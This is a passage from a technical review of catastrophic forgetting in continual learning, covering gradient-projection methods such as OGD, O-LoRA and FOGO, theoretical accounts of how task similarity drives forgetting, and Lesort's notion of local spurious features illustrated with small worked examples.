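Adding Fisher information to orthogonal projection can reduce accuracy if done carelessly. In *ONG*, Yadav, Mendoza and Korrapati (2025) multiplied both the new gradients and the stored ones by F⁻¹, then projected in the ordinary way. Average accuracy over 15 shuffled-digit tasks was 32.5%, compared with 82.7% for orthogonal gradient descent. One possible reason is that an update must be orthogonal to ∇f to preserve an old output, but this procedure makes it orthogonal to F⁻¹∇f instead. For example, if ∇f is (1,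 1) and F has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, then F⁻¹∇f is (0.25, 1). The update (1, −0.25) is orthogonal to F⁻¹∇f but changes the old output by 0.75.

### Projecting less, and storing less

Projection can also protect earlier learning too much. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues, 2026) applies it only to some updates. The method compares each new gradient with a random sample of stored ones and finds the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. If the similarity is high, the method leaves the update unchanged. If it is intermediate, the method projects the gradient, and if it is low, it discards the update. The method cuts memory use by 90%.

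On five split-digit tasks, orthogonal gradient descent kept 99.9% accuracy on the first task but reached only 42.7% on the last, while the selective method scored 93.6% and 86.8%. Averaged over all five tasks, the selective method reached about 81%, plain training 76% and orthogonal gradient descent 68%. Compared with plain training, orthogonal gradient descent therefore lost more accuracy on new tasks than it preserved on old ones. Synaptic intelligence averaged about 97%, higher than all three. On shuffled digits, neither form of projection beat plain training on average. The selective rule is also incomplete, because a gradient that agrees with one stored direction may still conflict with another.

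*FOGO* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) reduces storage by compressing the directions of past updates. Its optimiser uses a random projection, which roughly preserves distances, to turn each row of an update into a much shorter list of numbers, and it groups recurring directions into clusters. At the end of a task, it freezes the centres of the important clusters and then removes most of the component of later updates that lies along them. The stored directions show where training moved the weights, so they are a less direct guide to the old outputs than output gradients or layer inputs.

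Nguyen and colleagues tested FOGO on a domain-incremental benchmark in which the same seven classes appear as photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. FOGO builds on Muon, an optimiser that evens out the strength of the different directions in an update. It reduced forgetting from Muon's 9.4 points to 6.8, but average accuracy stayed at about 88%. Standard replay with the Adam optimiser had 9.8 points of forgetting and needed 57.4 megabytes of stored data, compared with 0.55 for FOGO.

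For task sequences without replay, the compressed memory is not enough, so FOGO stores a full set of directions for each layer. This version reached 72.1% accuracy on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, against 70.7% for gradient projection memory, but the difference was about as large as the variation between runs. The gain was clearer in LLaVA-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. After training on ten types of question in turn, total forgetting was 7.1 points with FOGO and 18.1 with the common optimiser AdamW, and average accuracy was 62.5% with FOGO and 60.7% with AdamW.

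### Projection in language models

Storing hundreds of full gradients is impractical for a model with billions of weights. Most projection methods for language models therefore build on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes an original weight matrix W and trains two smaller matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. A reduces the layer's input to a few numbers, and B expands them to the size of the layer's output. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and A reduces the input to 8 numbers, LoRA trains 16,000 weights instead of a million.

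*Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (Wang, Chen et al., 2023) introduced O-LoRA, which trains a new adapter for each task and freezes the earlier ones. A penalty pushes the directions in the new adapter's A matrix towards right angles with those in the old A matrices. The method requires no stored gradients, but it assumes that the old adapters capture the directions that mattered to the old tasks.

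"Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning" tested O-LoRA by training the language model T5-large on a series of text-classification tasks. A single adapter shared by all tasks ended with an average accuracy of 43.7%. Giving each task its own adapter and freezing the old ones raised this to 66.4%, and adding the orthogonality penalty raised it to 75.8%, close to the 80.0% reached by joint training on all tasks at once. Freezing the old adapters accounted for more of the improvement than orthogonality did. On a longer series of 15 tasks, O-LoRA reached 69.6% and joint training 76.5%.

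The penalty also helped preserve general knowledge. A version of LLaMA-7B scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%. After further training on the classification tasks, it scored 33.6% with O-LoRA and 28.6% with separate adapters but no penalty.

### Gaps in the protection of adapters

Keeping A orthogonal does not always protect the output of BA. Suppose A = (1, 0) and B = 1, so the adapter outputs 1 for the old input (1, 0). If later training leaves A unchanged but changes B to 1.5, the output becomes 1.5. Wang, Su and Ma (2026), in *Bilinear Optimization Divergence*, analyse this problem and propose two remedies. If all tasks share one adapter, B needs to be frozen after the first task. A new adapter can instead start with an A that gives zero for the main directions of the old inputs and keep it that way, so that BA also gives zero for them whatever B becomes.

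Optimisers cause a further leak when they rescale the step for each weight separately, as Adam does. If the protected direction is (1, 2), a projected gradient might be (2, −1), which is at a right angle to it. Adam's first step would make the two entries equal in size, giving (1, −1), which is no longer at a right angle to (1, 2). Projecting the finished step as well as the gradient fixes this. With both corrections, O-LoRA's forgetting in the language model Qwen3-8B fell from 2.20 to 0.43 points over four tasks, and average accuracy rose from 80.3% to 81.3%. In some of the other comparisons, though, stricter protection did not improve the final results.

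Strict separation can also reduce transfer between related tasks. *CoDe-LoRA* (Liu, Fang and He, 2026) compares O-LoRA with and without its penalty on the same sequence of tasks. Without the penalty, about 5% of each update (by squared size) lay in directions that earlier tasks had used. The penalty removed nearly nine tenths of this overlap, but the score for transfer to the next task fell from 49.5 to 43.7. The comparison used one task order and one random seed.

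Their own method combines a shared adapter, which uses projection, with a separate adapter for each task. It chooses between them by comparing the input with examples from each task. It reached 80.4% on the shorter benchmark and 79.1% on the one with 15 tasks. The shared adapter alone reached 75.6% and 65.0%, no better than O-LoRA, while the separate adapters alone reached 79.3% and 76.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the separate adapters.

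People who fine-tune a downloaded model also usually lack the original training data. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) tries to estimate the missing pre-training gradients. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) does not need them. It confines updates to the weakest singular directions of each weight matrix, assuming that the strong ones hold most of what the model has learned. This fits the finding by Kallel and colleagues that changes at the spectral edge did more damage than changes in the bulk. Protecting up to 99% of the directions substantially improved retention while the model still learned the new task well, and in large models it nearly eliminated forgetting.

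### Why some forgetting remains

Stored gradients go out of date as the weights change. Suppose the score for an old input is the product ab, with a = b = 1. Its gradient is (1, 1), so projection allows a to rise by t while b falls by t. The score is then (1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t², which is 0.99 when t = 0.1 but 0.75 when t = 0.5. Recalculating the gradient after each small change would keep the score at 1, but that requires the old input. This explains why Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates made their method worse.

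Yadav and colleagues also tested OGD+, a variant that stores some old examples and recalculates their gradients after each later task. After 15 shuffled-digit tasks, first-task accuracy was 74.7% with OGD+ and 38.9% with the original method. The updated gradients probably account for much of the difference, although OGD+ also stores more gradients and so covers more of the old task.

Projection protects only the inputs it has sampled and others that depend on the same directions. In the linear example, suppose the old task had also included an unsampled input, (0.8, 0.6), for which the original weights gave an output of 0.8. After projection has moved the weights to (1, 1), the output is 1.4. Farajtabar and colleagues attribute some of the remaining forgetting to gaps in sampling, although they saw diminishing returns from storing more than 200 gradients per task.

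The method stores only a sample of gradients to save memory. The small digit network has about 90,000 weights, so 200 gradients contain 18 million numbers, over a hundred times as many as 200 digit images, and the total grows with every task. Gradient projection memory and PCA-OGD, a variant of orthogonal gradient descent, reduce storage by keeping only the main directions, which leaves the rest unprotected.

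Finally, the free directions run out. In the linear example, the first two tasks use up both directions, so projection reduces every later gradient to zero. In a larger network, Saha and colleagues found that 78% of the gradient space was already blocked after the network had learned five dissimilar image collections. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) finds a complete block too restrictive and allows some movement along the less important stored directions. Large language models seem to have more room, because the remaining 1% of directions can be enough for a new task, but that result does not show how many tasks they could learn in succession.

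Even perfect protection of the old outputs would not solve class-incremental learning, because the network would still not have learned to distinguish classes from different tasks, such as a car from a bus. Saha and colleagues found that a replay method beat gradient projection memory in this setting, and they consider some replay of old data unavoidable.

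## What does theory say determines how much is forgotten?

A theory of forgetting has to explain why overlap between tasks can cause interference and why complete overlap need not. Projection methods assume that two tasks interfere where they depend on the same directions in weight space, which seems to imply that a network forgets more when the tasks overlap more. But two identical tasks overlap completely, and a network that has learned one of them perfectly has nothing to change for the other.

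### A wide network as a linear model

Exact results are hard to get for ordinary networks, because the effect of changing one weight depends on the values of the others. Theorists therefore often replace the network with a linear approximation around its starting weights w₀:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + φ(x) · (w − w₀), with φ(x) = ∇f(x; w₀)

The gradient φ(x) has one entry for each weight and serves as a fixed list of features of the input x. The output is linear in the weights, though it can still be a complicated function of x. The dot product φ(x) · φ(x′), called the neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly a training step on x′ also moves the output for x. Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that this kernel stays constant during training if the layers are infinitely wide.

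A toy network shows why width matters. Its output is the sum of m products aᵢbᵢ, divided by √m, and every weight starts at 1 or −1. To raise the output by 1, gradient descent moves each weight by about 1/(2√m), which is 0.05 for m = 100 and 0.005 for m = 10,000. The gradient for aᵢ is bᵢ/√m, so this gradient changes by about 5% in the smaller network and 0.5% in the larger one. In a very wide network, many tiny weight changes add up to a large change in the output but leave the features almost the same.

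*Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) uses this approximation to describe continual learning as a chain of regressions. Each new task adds a correction that fits only what the model still gets wrong.

### What moves the old outputs

Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, define forgetting as squared output drift. They take the test inputs of an old task and add up the squared changes in the model's outputs since the end of that task:

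Δ = Σ [f_later(x) − f_old(x)]²

In classification, f is the score of the correct class. This score can drift far without changing accuracy, as long as the same label still scores highest.

The simplest case has one old input with features a and one new input with features b. Let r be the error that remains on the new input before training on it, meaning its target minus the model's current output. Gradient descent moves the weights along b until this error is gone, which takes a change of r b/(b · b). The old output therefore moves by

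drift = r (a · b)/(b · b) = ‖a‖ × cos θ × r/‖b‖

where θ is the angle between a and b. Drift needs all three factors. If the old features have no length, the tasks are at right angles, or the model already gets the new input right, the old output stays where it was.

Theorem 1 in the paper extends this to whole tasks. It arranges the feature vectors of each task as the rows of a matrix and applies a singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into USVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in weight space, S holds the spread of the data along each of them, and U converts the result back into one number per example. With A for the old task and B for the new one,

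Δ = ‖U_A S_A O M r‖², where O = V_Aᵀ V_B and M = S_B (S_B² + λI)⁻¹ U_Bᵀ

The product is easiest to read from the right. The vector r now lists the remaining errors on all the new examples. M turns them into the distance the weights move along each of the new task's directions. (λ is the strength of a penalty on moving the weights and can be very small.) M roughly divides each error by the spread of the new data, so an error along a direction in which those data barely vary takes a large move to correct. The overlap matrix O contains the cosines between the old and new directions, and it keeps only the part of the movement that lies in directions the old task uses. S_A multiplies that part by the spread of the old data, and U_A leaves the total length unchanged.

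If several tasks follow, their drifts add up before the squaring. A later task can therefore undo the damage of an earlier one.

Doan and colleagues also derive a simpler upper bound from principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one task's subspace and any direction in the other's. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of O. For one later task,

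Δ ≤ σ₁² × cos²θ₁ × ‖M r‖²

where σ₁ is the largest spread of the old data, θ₁ is the smallest principal angle and ‖M r‖ is the total distance the weights move. For several later tasks, the paper simply adds up these terms, which can be too low. Two drifts of 1 in the same direction make a drift of 2, whose square is 4 and not 2. The sum needs an extra factor equal to the number of later tasks.

From this bound Doan and colleagues conclude that forgetting gets worse as two tasks become more closely aligned.

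### Why the most similar tasks need not interfere most

A linear model with two weights is enough to test that conclusion. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1), so the correct output is the sum of the input's two entries. The old input is (1, 0), with target 1. Training on it from zero weights ends at (1, 0). The new input is (cos θ, sin θ), with target cos θ + sin θ.

The model currently outputs cos θ for the new input, so the remaining error is sin θ. Plain training removes it by moving the weights by sin θ × (cos θ, sin θ). The output for the old input then changes by sin θ cos θ, and the squared drift is

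Δ = sin²θ cos²θ = ¼ sin²(2θ)

| Angle | Overlap (cos θ) | Remaining error (sin θ) | Squared drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15° | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 75° | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At 90°, the weights move a long way, but in a direction that doesn't affect the old output. At 0°, any movement would fully affect the old output, but the model has nothing left to learn, so the weights don't move. The old output drifts most at angles in between. This agrees with Theorem 1, which includes the remaining error. That error and the overlap both depend on the angle, so it would be a mistake to vary the overlap while treating the error as fixed.

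Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) prove the general version in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* They study linear models with more weights than any one task needs, and they assume that some setting of the weights solves all the tasks. With two tasks, the model is certain to retain the old one, whatever the labels, exactly when every principal angle is 0° or 90°. They attribute the opposite conclusion by Doan and colleagues to a loose upper bound.

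An example with three weights, whose true values are all 1, shows that the bound can be loose. The old inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the new ones are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The tasks share one direction, so the smallest principal angle is 0° and its cosine is 1. Training on the new task changes only the weight that the old task never used, so the drift is zero. The bound is 1 because it applies the largest cosine to the whole weight change.

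### When tasks disagree

The result changes if the two tasks do not share a solution. Suppose the new task's true weights are (−1, 1) instead of (1, 1). At 0°, the new task has the same input as the old one but the target is −1, so the model has to reverse its answer and the squared drift is 4. The squared drift falls to 0.25 at 45° and 0 at 90°. Forgetting is now greatest when the tasks are most closely aligned, so the warning by Doan and colleagues holds for tasks that require conflicting answers to similar inputs.

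Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, separate these two kinds of similarity. Their theory covers deep, very wide networks, and a simplified version of it gives a short formula for forgetting after two tasks:

F = 2 (γ_RF − γ_rule)

F is the squared error on the old training examples, relative to the size of their labels. γ_RF measures how much the features that matter for the labels lie in directions both tasks share. γ_rule measures how similarly the two tasks use those shared features. Shan and colleagues call the difference between γ_RF and γ_rule the conflict.

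Suppose both tasks use the same pictures, labelled 1 or −1, and the new task flips half the labels. The relevant features are identical, so γ_RF is 1, but the old and new labels are uncorrelated, so γ_rule is 0. The formula gives F = 2. Calculating the error directly gives the same result. The retrained network is off by 2 on half of the old examples, so its squared error is 4 on those and 0 on the rest, which averages to 2. If the new task flips no labels, γ_RF and γ_rule are both 1 and the network forgets nothing.

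To test this, Shan and colleagues built tasks from CIFAR-100 pictures, labeling some 1 or −1 and others 0. They varied how many pictures the tasks shared, how many of the shared pictures had nonzero labels, and how many of those labels changed sign. Forgetting after two tasks depended on how much the labels of shared pictures conflicted, not on the overall overlap between inputs. Two tasks can share many pictures labeled 0 in both without interfering much. Forgetting was harder to predict over longer sequences, since some sequences that caused equal forgetting after two tasks had very different effects later.

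All of this applies to networks with one head for all tasks. With separate heads, the theory predicts milder forgetting, but if the tasks are dissimilar enough, the network remembers the old tasks perfectly and fails to generalise on the new one.

### Long sequences and repeated tasks

A small angle between consecutive tasks causes little forgetting in a single step, but the forgetting can build up over many steps. In the two-weight example with a shared solution, jumping from the input at 0° to the one at 90° leaves the output for the first input unchanged. If the model instead gets there through 90 tasks, each one degree further round, every task moves the weights only slightly, and almost none of the movement brings them closer to the true weights. After the last task, the weights are about (1.99, 1), so the model outputs about 1.99 for the first input instead of 1.

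Evron and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that forgetting can come arbitrarily close to the maximum when a model sees each task once. They make consecutive tasks similar, which keeps the weights far from the shared solution, and they make most of the tasks nearly orthogonal to the last one. After training on the last task, the model therefore has high error on most of the earlier ones.

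Repetition changes the picture. If the model trains on two tasks in alternation, the squared error on the old one after n rounds in the example is

(cos²θ)²ⁿ⁻¹ × sin²θ

At 45°, forgetting falls from 0.25 after one round to about a millionth after ten. At 13°, it is 0.05 after one round and still 0.02 after ten. Forgetting is greatest at intermediate angles after one round, but after many rounds it is greatest at small angles, where each round of training corrects very little.

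With more than two tasks, forgetting still shrinks to zero if the tasks share a solution and keep returning in a fixed cycle or in random order. Evron and colleagues bound the worst case in both settings. For a fixed cycle, their bounds grow with the square of the number of tasks. For a random order, the expected forgetting is at most 9(d − r̄)/k regardless of the number of tasks, where d is the number of weights, r̄ is the average number of directions a task uses and k is how many times the model has trained on a task. These models use no countermeasure against forgetting other than seeing the old tasks again.

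### What projection guarantees

Orthogonal projection changes the overlap matrix to V_Aᵀ R Rᵀ V_B, where the columns of R are the directions that the method leaves free. Only movement along these directions contributes to the overlap, so the overlap is zero if the method has stored every direction of the old task.

Bennani and colleagues prove that, with fixed features, orthogonal gradient descent never changes the output for an old training example, over any number of later tasks, provided that example's gradient is in memory. The output φ(x) · w stays the same because φ(x) is fixed and every update to w is at a right angle to it. Protecting every old training example this way requires unlimited memory, or at least enough to cover every direction those examples use.

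They also derive upper bounds on the error for unseen examples. The bound for plain training includes a forgetting term that the bound for projection lacks. A smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error, and another method could still do better. On a benchmark of 200 bird species, where the network had over a thousand weights per training example, projection averaged 57.9% accuracy and plain training 53.9%, but synaptic intelligence reached 63.2%.

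In the two-weight example, projection ends at the true weights (1, 1) for every angle except 0°, where both answers are already correct. Training takes longer at small angles because each step corrects a share of the error proportional to sin²θ. At 10°, it takes about 33 times as many steps as at 90°.

In *The Ideal Continual Learner*, Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023) prove that if a series of linear regression tasks has a shared solution, projection finds one. More generally, a learner that keeps every weight setting that solves all the tasks so far will never forget, while one that discards some of these settings may lose the only ones that also work for a future task. In linear regression, the learner can store all these settings as one solution plus a list of the directions in which the weights can change without affecting earlier tasks. The list gets shorter with every task, but for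 a large network it starts out too long to store.

### Choosing which directions to store

When memory is limited, the choice of which directions to store matters. Orthogonal gradient descent stores the gradients of randomly chosen examples. Doan and colleagues proposed PCA-OGD, which calculates the gradients of a larger sample (up to 3,000 examples) and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to store only the directions along which they vary most. If the method stores d directions per task, the bound on drift contains σ_{d+1}, the largest spread left out, instead of σ₁, the largest spread overall. The benefit is therefore greatest when a few directions account for most of the variation.

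The table gives their results from 2021, with 100 stored directions or examples per task. The figures are average forgetting in percentage points.

| Method | Shuffled digits | Rotated digits | Split digits | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 14.88 | 29.57 | 2.02 | 22.69 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 3.81 | 13.44 | 2.08 | 6.56 |
| A-GEM | 7.29 | 9.86 | 2.82 | 31.36 |
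| OGD | 9.72 | 16.52 | 0.37 | 8.27 |
| PCA-OGD | 9.11 | 11.67 | 0.28 | 5.39 |

PCA-OGD did best on the split CIFAR-100 tasks, where it also had the highest average accuracy (72.7%, compared with 69.8% for OGD and 56.1% for plain training). On rotated digits, it achieved a similar result to OGD with half the memory.

On shuffled digits, choosing the main directions was not much better than choosing examples at random, because the random shuffles spread the gradients over many directions. Fifty directions captured 53% of the variation, compared with 81% for rotated digits and 72% for CIFAR-100. Elastic weight consolidation forgot least on the shuffled digits, but its average accuracy was 79.7%, below the two projection methods' 81.0% and 81.4%, so it must have learned the new tasks less well.

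Doan and colleagues found very little overlap between the shuffled-digit tasks, yet plain training still lost nearly 15 points of accuracy, which the theory may not fully explain. Small overlaps can add up over 15 tasks, but the features may also have changed during training.

### When the features move

Doan and colleagues checked the second possibility by tracking the kernel, which stayed roughly constant after the first task on split CIFAR-100. On the shuffled and rotated digits, it moved further from its starting value with every task, so the stored gradients went out of date.

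Bennani and colleagues had already measured how much harm this does by comparing the original method with OGD+, their variant that recalculates the old gradients after every task.

| Benchmark | Weights per training example | Forgetting, OGD | Forgetting, OGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled digits | 2 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Rotated digits | 2 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 28 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| Bird species | 1,166 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

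Fresh gradients cut forgetting by about half on rotated digits but made no difference where the network had many weights per example. That is the pattern one would expect if features move mainly in smaller networks. But projection still lost 13 points on the bird pictures, where the fixed-feature assumption should hold best. Stale gradients seem unable to explain that loss, and the likelier cause is the limited memory, since the guarantee covers only stored examples. (The CIFAR-100 figure is also far above the 8.27 that Doan and colleagues later reported for the same method, so the absolute numbers depend heavily on the setup.)

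Models with fixed features also leave out how networks learn useful features from their data, which matters in practice. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) studies small networks that do learn features. A "teacher" network generates the correct outputs for random inputs, and a "student" network learns to match them. The student trains on one teacher and then on another, with a separate output head for each. Each teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two, so it can represent both.

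The student forgot most when the two teachers' input weights were at an intermediate angle. With identical teachers, its error on the old task rose quickly but settled at a low level. With teachers at right angles, forgetting began after a delay and again stayed small. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student can assign one hidden unit to each of two unrelated teachers but cannot easily separate teachers that are partly alike. They also cite 2020 experiments on real images by Ramasesh and colleagues, in which intermediate similarity caused the most forgetting.

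The curve resembles the one from linear regression, but the angle has a different meaning. Evron and colleagues vary the angle between the inputs of two tasks, whereas Lee and colleagues draw the inputs for both tasks from the same distribution and vary the features that determine the answers. Neither result therefore confirms the other, although their agreement is encouraging.

Lee and colleagues distinguish similar features from similar readouts, the weights that turn features into answers. Telling odd from even digits and telling digits up to 4 from larger ones may need the same features but different readouts. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but could share a readout. In wide networks, which tasks caused the least forgetting depended on when it was measured. The peak during training was lowest when the features were unrelated and the readouts identical,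 but forgetting at the end of training was lowest when both were identical. *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning* (2024) studies the same distinction in a linear teacher-student model, on the grounds that the separate effects of input and output similarity were still poorly understood.

### Deep networks that can get stuck

*Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general results so far. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. Networks with ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) and no constant terms are homogeneous. The analysis covers networks of any depth in which every layer learns, and it does not assume fixed features or infinite width. It assumes that the network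 is trained to completion on each task, with a vanishingly weak penalty on moving the weights.

Under these conditions, learning a task moves the weights to the nearest point, up to overall scale, at which the network classifies all of that task's examples correctly by a set margin. In linear models, the set of such points is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the tasks' sets share a point, moving the weights to each set in turn, over and over, leads to a shared point, so repeating the tasks eventually eliminates forgetting. In deeper networks, the sets may not be convex, and repetition can fail to eliminate forgetting.

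Schliserman and colleagues prove this with two tasks and a model that has four weights:

f(x) = (u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂

Each task has one example, at roughly (0.11, 1) and (0.11, −1), and both must get a score of at least 1. Setting u₁ to a little over 3 and the other weights to zero solves both. But training starts from zero, and the smallest change to the weights that fits the first example is to raise u₂ to about 1. The smallest change that then fits the second is to lower u₂ and raise v₂, which takes the score of the first example to about −1. Returning to the first task reverses this. The model never changes u₁, because the gradient for u₁ is proportional to u₁ and so is zero at the start. It therefore keeps forgetting one task whenever it learns the other, however often they repeat. The same failure occurs for a range of similar examples, and it can also arise from random starting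 weights.

If the network is smooth and starts close enough to a solution for all the tasks, training on them repeatedly in a fixed or random order converges to a shared solution, and forgetting shrinks exponentially. Schliserman and colleagues suggest that this theorem may describe the fine-tuning of large pretrained models, which often do fairly well on a new task before being trained on it. They do not measure whether real models start close enough for the theorem to apply.

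The effect of depth on forgetting remains unsettled. In the convergence theorem, the guaranteed speed usually gets worse as layers are added, which fits 2024 experiments in which deeper networks forgot more. Shan and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for very wide, single-head networks, where added depth reduces interference between tasks. These results do not strictly contradict each other, because Shan and colleagues calculate how much a network loses when it sees each task once. The theorem gives a limit on how slowly a network can recover over many repetitions, and a weaker guarantee does not prove that recovery will be slower.

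## How can accuracy fall when no important weight has changed?

A network whose weights stay the same gives an old picture the same scores as before. Its accuracy can still fall if the test uses different pictures or makes the network choose among more classes. Lesort objects to the weight-based account because of such losses, writing in an appendix to the 2022 paper that spurious correlation "can also decrease performance without modifying important weights".

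### Four kinds of feature

Lesort's definitions use a correlation, c(D, z, y), between having the feature z and belonging to class y in the dataset D. A feature is discriminative for class y if this correlation is much higher than for any other class:

c(D, z, y) ≫ c(D, z, y′) for every other class y′ in D

The sign ≫ means "much greater than", and Lesort sets no threshold for it. The table shows where each kind of feature is discriminative.

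| Kind of feature | Current task | Whole training sequence | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spurious | Yes | Yes | No |
| Local | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Local spurious | Yes | No | No |

A local feature is one that works in the current task. It may turn out to be good or spurious, but training has to select features before the later data arrive.

A network trained on all the tasks jointly would also learn to rely on an ordinary spurious feature, because that feature predicts the label throughout the training data. Lesort studied this case separately, using pictures with added coloured squares. A network relies on a local spurious feature only because it trains on one task at a time, so joint training or replay can correct the mistake.

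The short version of the paper, from 2023, gives the formal definition. A feature z is locally spurious for class y in task T, which belongs to the sequence S, if

c(T, z, y) ≫ c(T, z, y′) for every other class y′ in T, and

c(S, z, y) is not ≫ c(S, z, y″) for at least one other class y″ in S

The 2022 version leaves out the "not" by mistake, and without it good features would meet the second condition as well.

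Lesort illustrates the definition with two tasks that share the same labels. The first contains blue cars and yellow bikes, and the second contains yellow cars and blue bikes. In the first task, being blue has a correlation of 1 with "car" and −1 with "bike". If the tasks are equally large, half of all the cars and half of all the bikes are blue, so both correlations are 0 across the two tasks combined. A network that learned "blue means car" would get every picture in the second task wrong.

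In this example, the two labels stay the same, so a network with unchanged weights would still classify every blue car and yellow bike correctly. Its accuracy drops only when the test includes the new colours. Accuracy on the old pictures can fall only if there are new classes that the network can mistake them for.

### Four classes and two numbers

The smallest case needs only four pictures, each consisting of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. A network first learns to tell A = (2, 1) from B = (−2, 1), and then C = (2, −1) from D = (−2, −1). Each pair has its own head, in which every class has two weights and gets the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The heads have no constant term (bias), and all their weights start at zero. A softmax turns the two scores in a head into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

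Gradient descent moves the weights of class A in the direction

Σ (y − p) x

where the sum runs over the pictures, p is the probability of class A for picture x, and y is 1 for a picture of A and 0 otherwise. At the start p is 0.5 for both pictures. Picture A contributes 0.5 × (2, 1) = (1, 0.5), and picture B contributes −0.5 × (−2, 1) = (1, −0.5). Their sum is (2, 0). The parts along x₂ cancel because x₂ is 1 in both pictures and so does nothing to tell them apart.

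The two pictures remain mirror images, so the parts along x₂ cancel at every later step. The weights for A end at (s, 0) and those for B at (−s, 0), where s > 0 grows with more training. Likewise, the weights for C end at (t, 0) and those for D at (−t, 0). With s = t = 1, the scores are as follows.

| Picture | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Score for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
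| B | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| D | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

Within each pair, accuracy is 100%. Among all four classes, A ties with C and B ties with D, so random tie-breaking gives 50% accuracy. The old head's weights have not changed since the end of the first task. Elastic weight consolidation would not have prevented the loss, because the new head's weights do not affect the choice between A and B. Their importance for the first task is therefore exactly zero, and the penalty does not constrain them.

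The old classes do even worse if the new head has larger weights. A softmax probability never quite reaches 1, so the weights keep growing the longer a head trains. With s = 1 and t = 1.5, picture A scores 2 for its own class and 3 for C. The network now misclassifies every A and B and classifies every C and D correctly. Average accuracy over the four classes is still 50%, but accuracy on the first task has fallen from 100% to 0%.

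In an appendix on this imbalance, Lesort splits each score into the length of the picture's feature vector, the length of the class's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between them, plus any bias. Training balances the lengths within each head but not between heads. Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, note that newer classes tend to have larger weights and biases when a network replays only a few old pictures. In the example, dividing each score by the length of its weight vector would remove this advantage but bring back the ties. Accuracy on A and B would rise from 0% to only 50%, because no head uses x₂.

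Joint training solves the problem in one step. With four classes, every probability starts at 0.25, and the four pictures add up to (0, 0). The direction for class A's weights is therefore A − 0.25 × (0, 0) = (2, 1), which is picture A itself. After one step with a learning rate of 0.1, the weights for A are (0.2, 0.1), and picture A scores 0.5 for A, −0.3 for B, 0.3 for C and −0.5 for D. The other three pictures also get their highest score for the right class.

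All four pictures can be classified correctly without changing the old head. If its weights stay at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), new weights of (1, −1) for C and (−1, −1) for D are enough. Picture A then scores 2 for A and 1 for C, while picture C scores 3 for C and 2 for A. But training the new head never produces these weights, because it compares C only with D, and x₂ is the same in both.

Lesort, Stoian and Filliat had already argued in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning* (2019) that penalizing weight changes cannot train a network to separate classes from different tasks. On three tasks of ten classes each, such penalties worked significantly better when the network was given the task each picture came from.

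The exact ties occur only because each pair is trained with its own head. If all four classes shared one softmax from the start, the first step on A and B would already give x₂ some weight, because a positive x₂ would be evidence against the absent classes C and D. But a shared head does not remove the wider problem, as the experiment with handwritten digits below shows.

### Misleading or merely insufficient?

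The feature "x₁ is positive" meets Lesort's definition of a local spurious feature for class A. Within the first task, it has a correlation of 1 with A and −1 with B. Over all four classes, in equal numbers, its correlation is about 0.58 with both A and C, so it no longer singles out A.

"Spurious" still doesn't fit x₁ well in the four-class example, because x₁ separates A from B and narrows four options down to two. The jointly trained network relies on it as well, but also needs x₂. In the example with blue and yellow vehicles, by contrast, colour predicts nothing over the whole sequence, and a network has to give up the rule it learned. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues describe an imaginary case with the same structure as the four-class example, in which colour separates the classes within each task and shape separates the tasks. Their term for the within-task features, "insufficient",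 fits better.

Lesort's definition covers both cases because it applies to one feature at a time and requires that feature to distinguish one class from all the others. Few features could do that among a hundred classes. Having wheels does not distinguish a car from a bus, so if cars and buses arrive in different tasks, wheels may count as a local spurious feature of cars. A combination of features can meet the requirement even when none of the individual features does. For example, "x₁ and x₂ are both positive" has a correlation of 1 with A over the whole sequence.

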